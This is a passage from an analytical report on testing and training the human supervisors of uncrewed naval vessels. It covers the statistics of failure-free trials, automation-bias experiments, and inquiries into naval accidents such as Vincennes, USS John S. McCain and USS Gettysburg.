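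Problems found late can also mean starting the tests again. If operators overlook a warning because it is too small, engineers will change the display, and the next test needs different operators because the first group now knows to look for the warning.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a USV gets through 100 close encounters without a failure. Its true failure rate might be zero, or it might be 2% and the vessel was lucky. If every trial independently has a chance p of failing, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

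(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) The bound is 3% after 100 clean trials, and showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials.

| Trials | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
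| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

One failure raises the bound by more than half. Testers therefore need to decide before testing what counts as a failure, or someone may later dismiss a near miss as a sensor problem and not count it.

The rule also applies to operating hours if failures are equally likely at any time. After 300 hours without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as one per 100 hours.

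### Enemies and software updates

The calculation assumes that future encounters will resemble the tests. This is roughly true of weather and merchant traffic if the tests cover enough of both. An enemy, however, looks for situations that the tests missed. Suppose the software fails in one ordinary encounter in 10,000, but a radar decoy fools it nine times out of ten. A record of 3,000 encounters without a failure, none involving the decoy, gives no information about how often the software will fail once the enemy uses it.

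Jamming can also make vessels fail or call for help at the same time, so 30 vessels running the same software don't count as 30 independent trials.

A better way to test a vessel against an enemy is to give a skilled team jammers, decoys and a fixed amount of time to make the vessel fail. The report should state how long the team took, what equipment it needed and whether the operators noticed. If the team finds nothing in a week, the test still doesn't give a failure rate, but a commander learns roughly how much effort an attack would take.

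After a software update, the 3,000 clean trials belong to the old version. Engineers can rerun the recorded encounters on the new version to find faults the update introduced, but they may have adjusted it until it passed those encounters, so they also need fresh ones. If a contractor updates the software every month and a vessel has 100 close encounters a month, no version will have a sea record that supports a bound better than 3%. Leidos's 14,000 hours have the same weakness because they combine the records of different vessels and software.

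### What the US Navy has tested

The Navy has published most about its engine tests. In 2021 it asked industry about engines that could run for 720 hours, or 30 days, with no repairs or maintenance and "zero mission failures", according to a notice that SAM Daily (2021) reposted. Congress had made a 720-hour test a condition for developing large USVs. The U.S. Navy (2023) announced that the first engine passed in December 2023, on land in Virginia, after 100 hours of preliminary running. A year later, six industry teams had passed, according to the U.S. Navy (2024). Nobody could touch the engines during these runs, so the tests could not measure operator performance.

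The Navy concluded that the engines were reliable enough to power an uncrewed ship for 30 days, but one run without a failure is weak evidence for that. By the 3/n rule, an engine that ran for 720 hours without failing could still fail as often as once every 240 hours, which would let it complete only 5% of 30-day missions. To show with 95% confidence that an engine completes at least 90% of such missions, the Navy would need 29 runs without a failure. The six successes came from different teams, so they are encouraging about marine engines in general but can't be counted as six tests of one design.

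The number of attempts also matters, because an engine that passes after several failures has shown less reliability than one that passes the first time. The final team's testing lasted 78 days, from 19 June to 5 September 2024, for a 30-day run. Preparation may explain the difference, but the Navy didn't say in its announcement whether there were any restarts.

The company Blue Water has since run its propulsion system for more than 1,000 hours at sea, with electric power generation and a full set of sensors, according to Marine Link's *Blue Water Surpasses 1000 Hours of Ocean-Based Testing* (2026). This is a more realistic test than running it in a workshop, because the sea adds salt, motion and changing loads. But even 1,000 hours without a failure would only support an upper bound on the failure rate of one per 333 hours.

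Testing of whole vessels came next. In May 2026 the U.S. Navy (2026) selected seven companies to demonstrate medium USVs at sea by October. Jamison (2026) reports in *Navy Advances 7 Medium USV Concepts to Prototype Evaluation Phase* that the vessels had to be able to travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in moderately rough water with up to 25 tonnes of payload. That trip takes 100 hours, and a vessel that completed it once without a failure could still fail, on average, once every 33 hours.

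The Navy then ordered ten vessels from each of three companies for about $1.2 billion in total, an average of $40 million per vessel. Three other companies completed the project and qualified for a $15 million payment. According to Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026), the tests examined, "among other things", how well each vessel perceived its surroundings, followed the COLREGs and handled a long mission. The tests may also have covered operators, but the Navy has not published any measure of how well people supervised the vessels, or how many encounters each vessel had.

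Gassler and Trinque defended this faster approach to the Senate. They said that the Navy had learned a lot from years of work with prototypes and that industry was now mature enough to build vessels without more government-funded ones. Requiring companies to prove a vessel at sea before they can win an order is a sensible safeguard against buying one that doesn't work. But this requirement gives companies less reason to find out whether a tired sailor can supervise three vessels, because the published criteria reward the vessel's performance.

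Fleet exercises involve more of the team. Defense Daily's *Leidos MUSVs Successfully Operated With Navy At RIMPAC, Carrier Strike Group* (2026) reports Leidos's claim that Sea Hunter travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously during the 2026 Rim of the Pacific exercise. That distance would be more informative with a count of how often people intervened and why. The Maritime Executive reports that Seahawk practised refuelling with the destroyer USS Chafee before it deployed. Refuelling requires the destroyer's crew and the USV's operators to coordinate at close range, which makes it a good opportunity to record failed attempts, misunderstood orders and how quickly someone could stop the vessel. The Navy has released pictures of the practice but no such results.

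### Approval of merchant ships

Merchant ships also need approval from a classification society, a private body that checks ships against technical rules, often on behalf of governments. For a remote or autonomous function, a society would normally review an analysis of what could fail, then send surveyors to tests, where they might cut the communications link and check that the ship enters its planned fallback state.

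Such a test can show that the fallback works, but it shows little about the person ashore, who usually knows the surveyor is about to cut the link. A buyer should ask whether anyone has tested the operators without warning and with the number of ships they will supervise in service. The Norwegian centre described earlier has increased that number gradually while keeping crews aboard, which lets it study its operators before their mistakes become dangerous. It would need to publish the results for other companies to benefit.

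### Testing operators with one surprise each

The operator stage is the easiest to do badly. Suppose the software makes a wrong recommendation in 1% of cases, and the navy wants the team to act on a wrong recommendation in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. Operators then have to catch more than 90% of the errors. If they catch all 30 errors that testers insert, the upper bound on their miss rate, which the 3/n rule approximates, is just under 10%.

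Since repeated errors make an operator suspicious, a realistic test uses 30 operators and shows each one a single system error after a long stretch of correct advice. This costs more than testing one operator 30 times, but it measures how people react to their first failure, which matters most aboard a ship with a very reliable system.

In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors. It missed one target, which 34% of participants caught, and raised one false alarm, which 67% caught. If supervisors at sea performed similarly, they would catch only about a third of the contacts that the automation missed.

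Participants who didn't detect the failures also came to trust the automation more. From their point of view, it had performed perfectly. When a supervisor finishes a quiet watch more confident in the software, it may therefore have worked properly or the supervisor may have missed a failure, and only a recording can show which.

In an older laboratory study, *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, more participants noticed a failure when it occurred in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than when it occurred in the last ten. A test that inserts its error early in the watch will probably overstate how well the operators notice errors.

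### Practising with a system that fails

Warning trainees that a system can fail is less effective than letting them see it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students and a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system mostly ran itself, but occasionally a valve leaked or a sensor broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. Students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but they had to click to see each one.

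All the students first learned to find faults by hand and were told that the aid might fail. During training with the aid, half of them saw it handle ten faults perfectly. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten, and the experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had caught. In the test, the aid raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

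At the first missing alarm, 80% of the students who had only been warned failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missing alarms in training. At the second, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned group had learned nearly as much from one failure during the test as the others had from training, but at sea that first failure could lead to the loss of a ship.

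But practice with missing alarms didn't help students catch the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of them followed it, split almost equally between the two groups. The training had taught them to watch the system when the aid gave no alarm, but not to question its diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by Manzey's group, by contrast, trainees who saw wrong diagnoses checked later ones more carefully but didn't watch the system more closely between alarms.

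This suggests that practice with echoes the system has discarded will not prepare a USV supervisor for a militia vessel it has labelled as a fishing boat. Instructors need to include both in training, along with bad manoeuvres and lost links.

Trainees also need to learn how to interpret the evidence. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings during earlier faults, while those who followed it had looked at 49%. Yet one in five of those who followed it had opened every reading needed to prove it wrong. A trainee who opens the camera picture and still mistakes a militia vessel for a fishing boat needs lessons in telling them apart rather than another reminder to check.

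The groups were small and the participants were students. The test also took place on the same day as the training with the aid, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. A crew that trains in January may have stopped watching for missing alarms by June, so a navy should repeat the exercise and record how the results change.

### When errors are too rare to learn from

Ordinary practice won't provide these lessons once a system is very reliable. If its advice is right 99% of the time, the chance that a trainee sees no error in 100 cases is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. For 95% of trainees to see at least one error, each needs about 300 cases, or about 3,000 if the advice is right 99.9% of the time.

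Trainees need even more cases to see every kind of error. If half the errors are missed contacts and half are wrong labels, only about 15% of trainees will see both in 100 cases. The rest will finish the course without having seen both, though Bahner and colleagues' results suggest that they need to.

Because errors are rare in service, instructors have to insert them in training, which gives trainees a false idea of how often the system fails. Instructors can limit this by telling trainees the true error rate, and by holding separate sessions for learning to recognise failures and for long periods of work in which errors are as rare as in service. They should also show each trainee every error he or she missed, because the people who miss errors most need the lesson and will otherwise leave believing that nothing went wrong.

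### Specialists and their careers

People who stay in a job longer see more failures. If a USV's software fails in an instructive way once a year on average, about 14% of sailors on a two-year tour will never see such a failure. Over six years, almost all sailors would see at least one.

The US Navy is creating careers that could keep people in this work. Besides the robotics warfare specialists and early commands already described, it has set up a career path in unmanned systems for warfare officers, according to Captain Garrett Miller, who leads Surface Development Group One. Fletcher also quotes him as saying that working with fully autonomous vessels requires a "completely different mindset".

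Naval aviation offers a model in the specialist warrant officers it created to operate the MQ-25, an uncrewed aircraft that refuels others in flight. An essay published by the U.S. Naval Institute explains that these officers don't have to compete for promotion, so they can concentrate on becoming experts. It also recommends that specialists inspect an autonomous aircraft before each mission, explain its behaviour to pilots and approve software updates before anyone flies with them. The essay compares certifying an AI to certifying a pilot, who needs separate qualifications for the F/A-18 fighter and the P-8 patrol aircraft. At sea too, approval of an AI should apply to only one combination of software, vehicle and mission.

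The essay offers no trial results to support these proposals. Relying on specialists is also a problem if other officers learn less as a result. The tactical action officer who acts on a USV's report may never have operated the vessel, so that officer also needs to practise handling its errors.

The Navy's leaders accept that preparing people has fallen behind. Arthur Barber, a member of a national commission on the Navy's future, told a hearing that the service had emphasised the vessels much more than "the people, the payloads, the piers", according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Sees a Big Bill Coming Due for Extended Overseas Deployments*. Admiral Kilby said a new centre near Norfolk, Virginia, will work out how to integrate the medium USVs into fleet operations, but he was "not satisfied with where we are". The first of the 30 vessels are due before October 2027, so the centre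 has about a year to prepare crews for them.

### Keeping the skill to work without the aid

An experienced captain who uses a collision-avoidance aid for years may lose skills, and a junior officer who has always used one may never acquire them. The second problem is harder to notice because there is no earlier performance to compare with. The paper *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* considers whether both can happen without the person realising it. It also points out that autopilots have made flying safer, so a navy shouldn't respond by removing useful aids.

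Evidence from ships' bridges is limited. The students in the submarine task kept their manual skill, but they had used the automation for a short session rather than for years. *Investigation on the impact of human-automation interaction in maritime operations* describes a more relevant experiment, in which deck officer cadets had to recognise an emergency that developed after the autopilot failed. Repeating such a test every year with the same officers would show whether their skills were improving or declining.

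The obvious precaution is to practise regularly without the aid. A junior officer might deal with 400 crossings a year. If the aid is off only during breakdowns, perhaps 1% of the time, the officer will handle four crossings without it. That number rises to about 80 if the captain turns off the aid's display for one watch in five.

The aid can keep running in the background during those watches, with its advice hidden unless the captain decides the ship is in danger. Afterwards, the officer can compare each decision with what the aid would have recommended. The ship also gets a record of how well its officers do without help, which a navy needs to judge whether they rely on the aid appropriately. This practice is best done in open water with light traffic, followed by harder cases in a simulator.

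### Signs that a team is not ready

A commander who has to decide whether a team can deploy will rarely have 3,000 trials to look at. Some warning signs are visible without them:

- Nobody knows how many encounters the current software version has handled, or the figure on offer includes older versions.
- The test report gives hours and miles but doesn't count interventions, restarts or abandoned runs.
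- Operators knew when each test failure would happen, or have practised with only one type of failure.
- Two operators on the same watch give different answers when asked what the vessel will do if its link fails.
- The team has practised taking over one vessel but will supervise three.
- Officers do much worse when the aid is switched off, or nobody has switched it off to find out.
- Only a contractor's engineer can tell a software fault from jamming, and that engineer will not be aboard.
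- In exercises, no operator has ever stopped the vessel or rejected its advice. The system may have been perfect, but the operators may also have stopped checking.

Any of these is a reason to restrict the team until it has fixed the problem. It could sail with one vessel instead of three, stay away from heavy traffic or leave the weapons ashore. An armed team also has to pass the tests and reviews that weapons policy requires.

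## What naval accidents show about reliance on automation

A human-machine team that passes its tests can still fail in service. The inquiry that follows is often the fullest public account of how a working crew used its systems. The crews in these inquiries were trained sailors and soldiers in real danger, whereas most experiments on machine advice use students.

To show automation bias, meaning that a crew trusted the machine too much, an investigator has to establish what the machine's output was, that somebody acted on it without checking, and that there was time and evidence to check it. People often cite automation bias after an accident, but in most of the following cases at least one of the three is missing.

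### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and military aircraft. The ship's radar detected the Airbus at about 06:47 UTC. Seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people aboard.

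The ship's Aegis combat system recorded a steadily climbing aircraft that was flying at about 12,000 feet and 380 knots when the crew fired. Its transponder was sending a civilian code. But operators in the combat information centre reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, traced the F-14 label to a military code that one operator had read on his console. The operator had probably left the identification equipment pointed at the airfield, so it could have picked up a military aircraft there while the airliner flew on. A sailor also checked a list of commercial departures but missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late.

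Captain Will Rogers had authority to fire in self-defence. He also told the regional task force commander that he intended to fire, and the commander agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. The ship sent most of its warnings on a military frequency that airliners don't monitor, and the airliner answered none of them.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated the USS Vincennes's 1988 shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655, concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed, and that stress and unconscious distortion of the data had misled the crew. More reliance on the system would probably have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought the ship's captain, Will Rogers, might not have fired if he had used only the system's own data.

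The naval analyst Steven Wills told the American Homefront Project that the case shows how "what you see on the screen can sometimes be deceptive". That is fair criticism of the layout, but the altitude shown on the small screen was right. The large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude, so somebody had to read it aloud from the small screen.

The case is therefore closer to disuse of automation than to automation bias, although nobody seems to have considered the altitude reading and rejected it. An operator reported what he expected to see, and the captain had no quick way to check the report against the reading.

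### A Patriot battery and a British Tornado

A case from land fits the label better. In March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) summarises the two inquiries. The American board found that the battery had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and had fired in self-defence. The aircraft's identification equipment was probably not working.

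Here the system's output was wrong and the crew accepted it, which is misuse. Shukla notes that nobody expected such missiles in that area, which gave the crew some reason for doubt. He argues that a deliberate pause might have let the system correct its classification or let the crew compare the track with other sources.

But the British board found that the battery lacked the communications equipment to see the wider air picture, so the crew had little to check the label against. One Patriot platoon leader, whom Shukla quotes, complained that so much happened at once in training that crews learned only to react. Automation bias probably played a part, but a more sceptical crew would still have lacked the wider picture.

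### USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The captain saw that the helmsman was having trouble steering and adjusting the speed at the same time, so he ordered that the helmsman keep the steering while a sailor at the next console, called the lee helm, took over the throttles.

The sailors accidentally moved the steering to the lee helm as well. They also unlinked the throttles of the two propellers, according to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*. The helmsman found that his wheel did nothing and reported a loss of steering. The steering worked, but the sailor at the lee helm didn't know that he had control of it.

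The captain ordered the ship to slow down, but the lee helmsman at first slowed only the port propeller. The starboard propeller kept pushing, which swung the ship further left, into the tanker's path. The collision at 05:24, about three minutes after the helmsman's report, killed ten sailors and injured 48.

Everyone on the bridge knew that the captain was in command, but the crew was confused about which console controlled the rudder. They were steering in a backup manual mode in which one console could take control without approval at the other. According to findings reprinted in PassageMaker, the consoles also had an emergency override button that could have restored control, but the crew did not use it.

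The two official inquiries agree on most of these facts but emphasise different causes. In its *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017), the U.S. Navy called the collision avoidable and mainly blamed complacency, over-confidence and failure to follow procedures. Its summary adds that nobody on the bridge was properly trained to operate the console during a steering failure. The captain had also disregarded advice to bring in a larger, more skilled watch team earlier.

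The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight of the destroyer *John S McCain*, which had led to weak training and procedures. In its full report, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019), the NTSB also found that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely.

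The NTSB's account is more useful to someone setting up a team. Requiring both stations to confirm a transfer of steering would prevent control from shifting to another console unnoticed, but telling the next crew to be less complacent would not.

The console gave no advice to accept or reject, so automation bias doesn't explain the accident. Distrust of automation may have contributed. If the crew used the backup mode because they disliked the computer-assisted one, they gave up a safeguard by avoiding automation. An investigator would have to ask them why they chose it.

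### USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed the leading jet after its two crew members had ejected, and both survived. The other passed just behind the trailing jet. The carrier group had been in the Red Sea for about a week, and had spent hours defending itself after its first strike on Houthi forces in Yemen.

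The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation a year later. The timeline below combines Shukla's account with Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:15 | Gettysburg reports losing Link 16, a network on which ships and aircraft share their positions |
| 18:17 | Strike aircraft take off |
| 20:03 | The strike aircraft start back; a radar plane tracks eight more incoming threats |
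| Just after 21:00 | Link 16 returns |
| 23:23 | Gettysburg detects two tracks |
| 23:24 or 23:25 | Gettysburg announces that it is engaging one track and fires |
| About 40 seconds later | Gettysburg fires at the other |
| Almost five minutes after the first report | The carrier group's battle watch captain has still not ordered a cease-fire |

The jets' tracks appeared on the ship's systems as "unknown" instead of "friendly". As far as the public accounts show, the systems labelled neither jet a missile. A warship recognises friendly aircraft using IFF (identification friend or foe), which sends a coded radio signal that a friendly transponder answers. Gettysburg's IFF had failed an average of 11 times a day in the previous week, according to Shukla. It failed five more times in the last five hours, and the crew did not report those failures to the carrier group.

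The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault and believed every friendly aircraft had landed. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and that the radar plane overhead had problems with its own radar.

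The chance that an object that doesn't reply to IFF is a missile depends on how well the equipment works. Suppose eight friendly aircraft and two missiles approach a ship. If the equipment misses one friendly reply in 100, about 96% of the objects that seem silent will be missiles. If it misses half of the replies, four friendly aircraft will seem silent, and only a third of the silent objects will be missiles. An operator who doesn't know about the fault will misjudge this chance, however carefully they think. And if the operator believes that all the friendly aircraft have landed, every silent object will look like a missile.

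Other evidence pointed to friendly aircraft. The leading jet had checked in with the carrier for landing and was flying at 2,000 feet and 300 knots. That speed (about 154 m/s) is roughly half that of the slower missile in the earlier calculation of decision times, and missiles of that kind fly much closer to the sea. Investigators concluded that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

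Gettysburg's captain commanded the group's air and missile defence, while an officer on the carrier controlled the fighters. The group used command by negation, so the captain could fire unless a superior forbade it. Investigators found that the admiral should have stopped the shot at the trailing jet. He would have had about 40 seconds to realise that the first shot was a mistake and get an order through, which seems a lot to ask. The silence that followed is harder to excuse, because by then someone had radioed "Stop shooting at us" and Gettysburg was tracking a third friendly jet.

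Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing factors: too little training together, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning subordinates did not challenge the captain firmly enough. Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

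Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's information, a finding the summary doesn't mention. The claim is plausible, since the crew assumed that IFF and Link 16 were working and gave too little weight to the jets' behaviour. Automation bias explains part of this case. But the crew on watch would probably have treated a missing IFF reply differently if the previous watch had told them about the fault, so the failed handover explains at least as much.

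### The small-boat tests of 2025

The US Navy's accidents with small uncrewed boats off California are much harder to classify, because the Navy has published no inquiry. In the first, the towing accident described at the start, an unintended command started a boat made by BlackSea Technologies.

The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* describes the second accident, which happened a few weeks later. A boat made by Saronic stopped unexpectedly during another test. While Navy operators were trying to diagnose a software problem, a BlackSea boat approached at high speed, rode up over the drifting boat's bow and appeared to keep going.

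Reuters (2025) reported that both accidents resulted from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. This explanation came from one anonymous source. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment.

The towing accident may have happened because the operator pressed the wrong button, or pressed the right one while the console was connected to the wrong boat. Or the outside software may have treated a harmless message as an order to start. Each possibility needs a different remedy, such as a guarded switch, a clear display of which boat is selected, or a test of how the two programs exchange messages.

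To explain the collision, investigators would need to know whether the moving boat detected the drifting one. If it did, they would need to find out why it didn't turn. If it did not, an operator would have had to stop it manually. The boat's speed is not public, but at 30 knots it would cover 500 metres in 32 seconds, and the operators were busy with the other boat, so they may have had no chance to intervene. Neither accident offers evidence of automation bias, since no report describes an operator accepting the software's output without checking it.

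### Sorting the causes

| Case | System's output | Best-supported causes | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Track data right; a military code attached to the wrong aircraft | Pressure of combat, poor display | No |
| Patriot battery | Wrong classification | Misuse, inadequate training, missing communications | Probably in part |
| John S. McCain | No advice involved | Confusion over which station had control, poor display, inadequate training | No |
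| Gettysburg | Friendly identification missing | Unreported faults, inadequate training together, pressure of combat, some misuse | In part |
| Towed boat | Unknown | An unintended command, perhaps with confusion over control | No evidence |
| Boat collision | Unknown | Software failure and human error, on one source's account | No evidence |

None of these cases is a clear example of disuse. This may be because of how incidents are investigated and described, rather than how operators behave. When a crew ignores a correct warning and nothing happens, no inquiry follows. When a crew holds fire on a real missile because it doubts the system, people may describe the result as an enemy success.

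Inadequate training is the least informative cause on the list. Investigators can describe almost any mistake as a lack of training, because someone with enough practice might have avoided it. The finding is useful only if they specify what the practice should have covered, such as taking steering control back from another console on John S. McCain, or bringing the carrier's own aircraft back during an attack in the case of Gettysburg.

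The role of pressure is also easy to overstate. The crews of Vincennes and Gettysburg had both been fighting, and both mistook an aircraft for the attack they expected. But a captain under attack still has to decide, and other crews in the same waters decided correctly. Pressure makes a poor display or an unreported fault more dangerous, so an inquiry should identify the specific weaknesses that pressure made worse.

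One way to weigh several causes is to imagine the accident without each of them in turn. With working IFF, Gettysburg would probably not have fired at either jet. If the new watch had known about the fault, the crew might have checked with the carrier before firing. A prompt cease-fire order would have come too late for the leading jet but could have protected others. These are judgments about what might have happened, but they help a navy decide what to fix first. Repairing the IFF would help prevent a repeat of this accident, while better handovers would also protect against faults in other equipment.

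### Questions for an investigator

Before blaming an operator's attitude to the machine, an investigator can ask these questions of the record:

| Question | Record needed | What the answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Was the system's output right? | Sensor data, replayed on the same software version | If it was right, suspect disuse, a poor display or expectation. If it was wrong, misuse is possible. |
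| Did the operator see it? | Screen recordings and a log of the displays opened | If not, suspect the display or the workload. |
| Which station and mode had control? | A timed log of every transfer, on one clock | If people's statements at the time differ from the log, they were confused about control. |
| Did the watch know about faults? | Fault log and handover notes | If not, look at who failed to pass on the information. |
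| Was there time and evidence for a check? | Voice circuits and other ships' tracks | If not, automation bias doesn't explain the accident. |
| What did superiors know and order? | Orders and voice recordings from the supervising ship | Long silence after a warning points to a command failure. |

Aegis tapes proved that Flight 655 was climbing, but they did not record where the operator who called it "descending" was looking. He may have misread the number, read another aircraft's number, or said what he expected without looking. Screen recording with eye-tracking might have shown which of these happened.

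The most valuable record from Gettysburg would show both what the IFF equipment received and what it displayed. If the ship received the jets' replies but never displayed them beside the tracks, the crew lacked information that the ship's equipment had. If the replies appeared briefly and then vanished, an attentive operator might have remembered them. Watchstanders described several faults of both kinds, including outdated identification data.

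Investigators should also interview people separately, before showing them the reconstruction. A helmsman who has seen the log of control transfers can no longer reliably say what he believed at the time. Interviewers should ask each person what they expected to happen next, because a wrong expectation often explains why they didn't look for more evidence.

Even a basic command log for the boats off California could show whether the towing accident began with a person or a program. The log would record who or what sent each command, which boat it was meant for and which boat acted on it.

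### Hindsight and selection

Accident reports cannot show how often crews wrongly rely on automation, because they leave out the watches that ended safely. Suppose a fleet stands 10,000 watches and has five accidents, and in four of the five the crew had not checked the system's output. The accident reports would be the same whether crews skipped the check on 8,000 of the 10,000 watches or on only 2,000. In the first case, the accident rate is one in 2,000 with or without the check. In the second, the rate is 16 times higher without the check than with it.

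The Gettysburg accident shows why the missing records of watches without accidents matter. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem was "across the board", not limited to cruisers, and that more than 30 surface warships had taken part in the fighting. If many of them had the same fault but shot down no friendly aircraft, the fault alone was not enough to cause the accident. To find out what else contributed, investigators would need to know how often friendly jets appeared as "unknown" on other ships and what those crews did next.

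Investigators also judge a crew's decisions knowing the outcome. In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know an outcome judge it to have been more predictable than people who don't. An investigator who knows that the tracks were Super Hornets will see their speed, their height and their call to the carrier as obvious clues. The crew saw these among many other signals, after hours in which some of the approaching objects had been missiles. The watchstanders may have had sufficient information, as the inquiry found, but that doesn't show they could have picked it out in two minutes.

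The same caution applies to evidence that supports an investigator's conclusion. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate near Vincennes, judged that the approaching aircraft was not a threat. His judgement suggests that another officer could have read the situation correctly, but the captain was not in the gun battle, and he gave his account after everyone knew the aircraft was an airliner.

The Navy also had an interest in the findings, since it investigated itself in all three of the warship cases. It kept parts of the John S. McCain inquiries privileged because of possible lawsuits. Its findings are not necessarily lenient. After the Gettysburg inquiry, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk". But readers of a redacted report cannot check how investigators weighed the captain's errors against faults in the equipment.

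A navy can reduce the effect of hindsight by replaying the recorded data to fresh crews in a simulator, mixed with real missile attacks so that the crews don't know which they are facing. If half of the crews also fire at the Super Hornets, punishing one captain will not prevent the next accident. If none of 20 crews fires, the captain's decision looks more unusual, though by the earlier rule for clean records, up to 14% of crews might still make the same decision.

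The Gettysburg incident also allows a comparison without a simulator. The crew tracked a third friendly jet that night and did not fire at it. Investigators could compare the three jets' tracks second by second, checking which replies appeared, who spoke and what the captain heard. This might show whether someone recognised the third jet or whether the crew stopped firing before they got to it.
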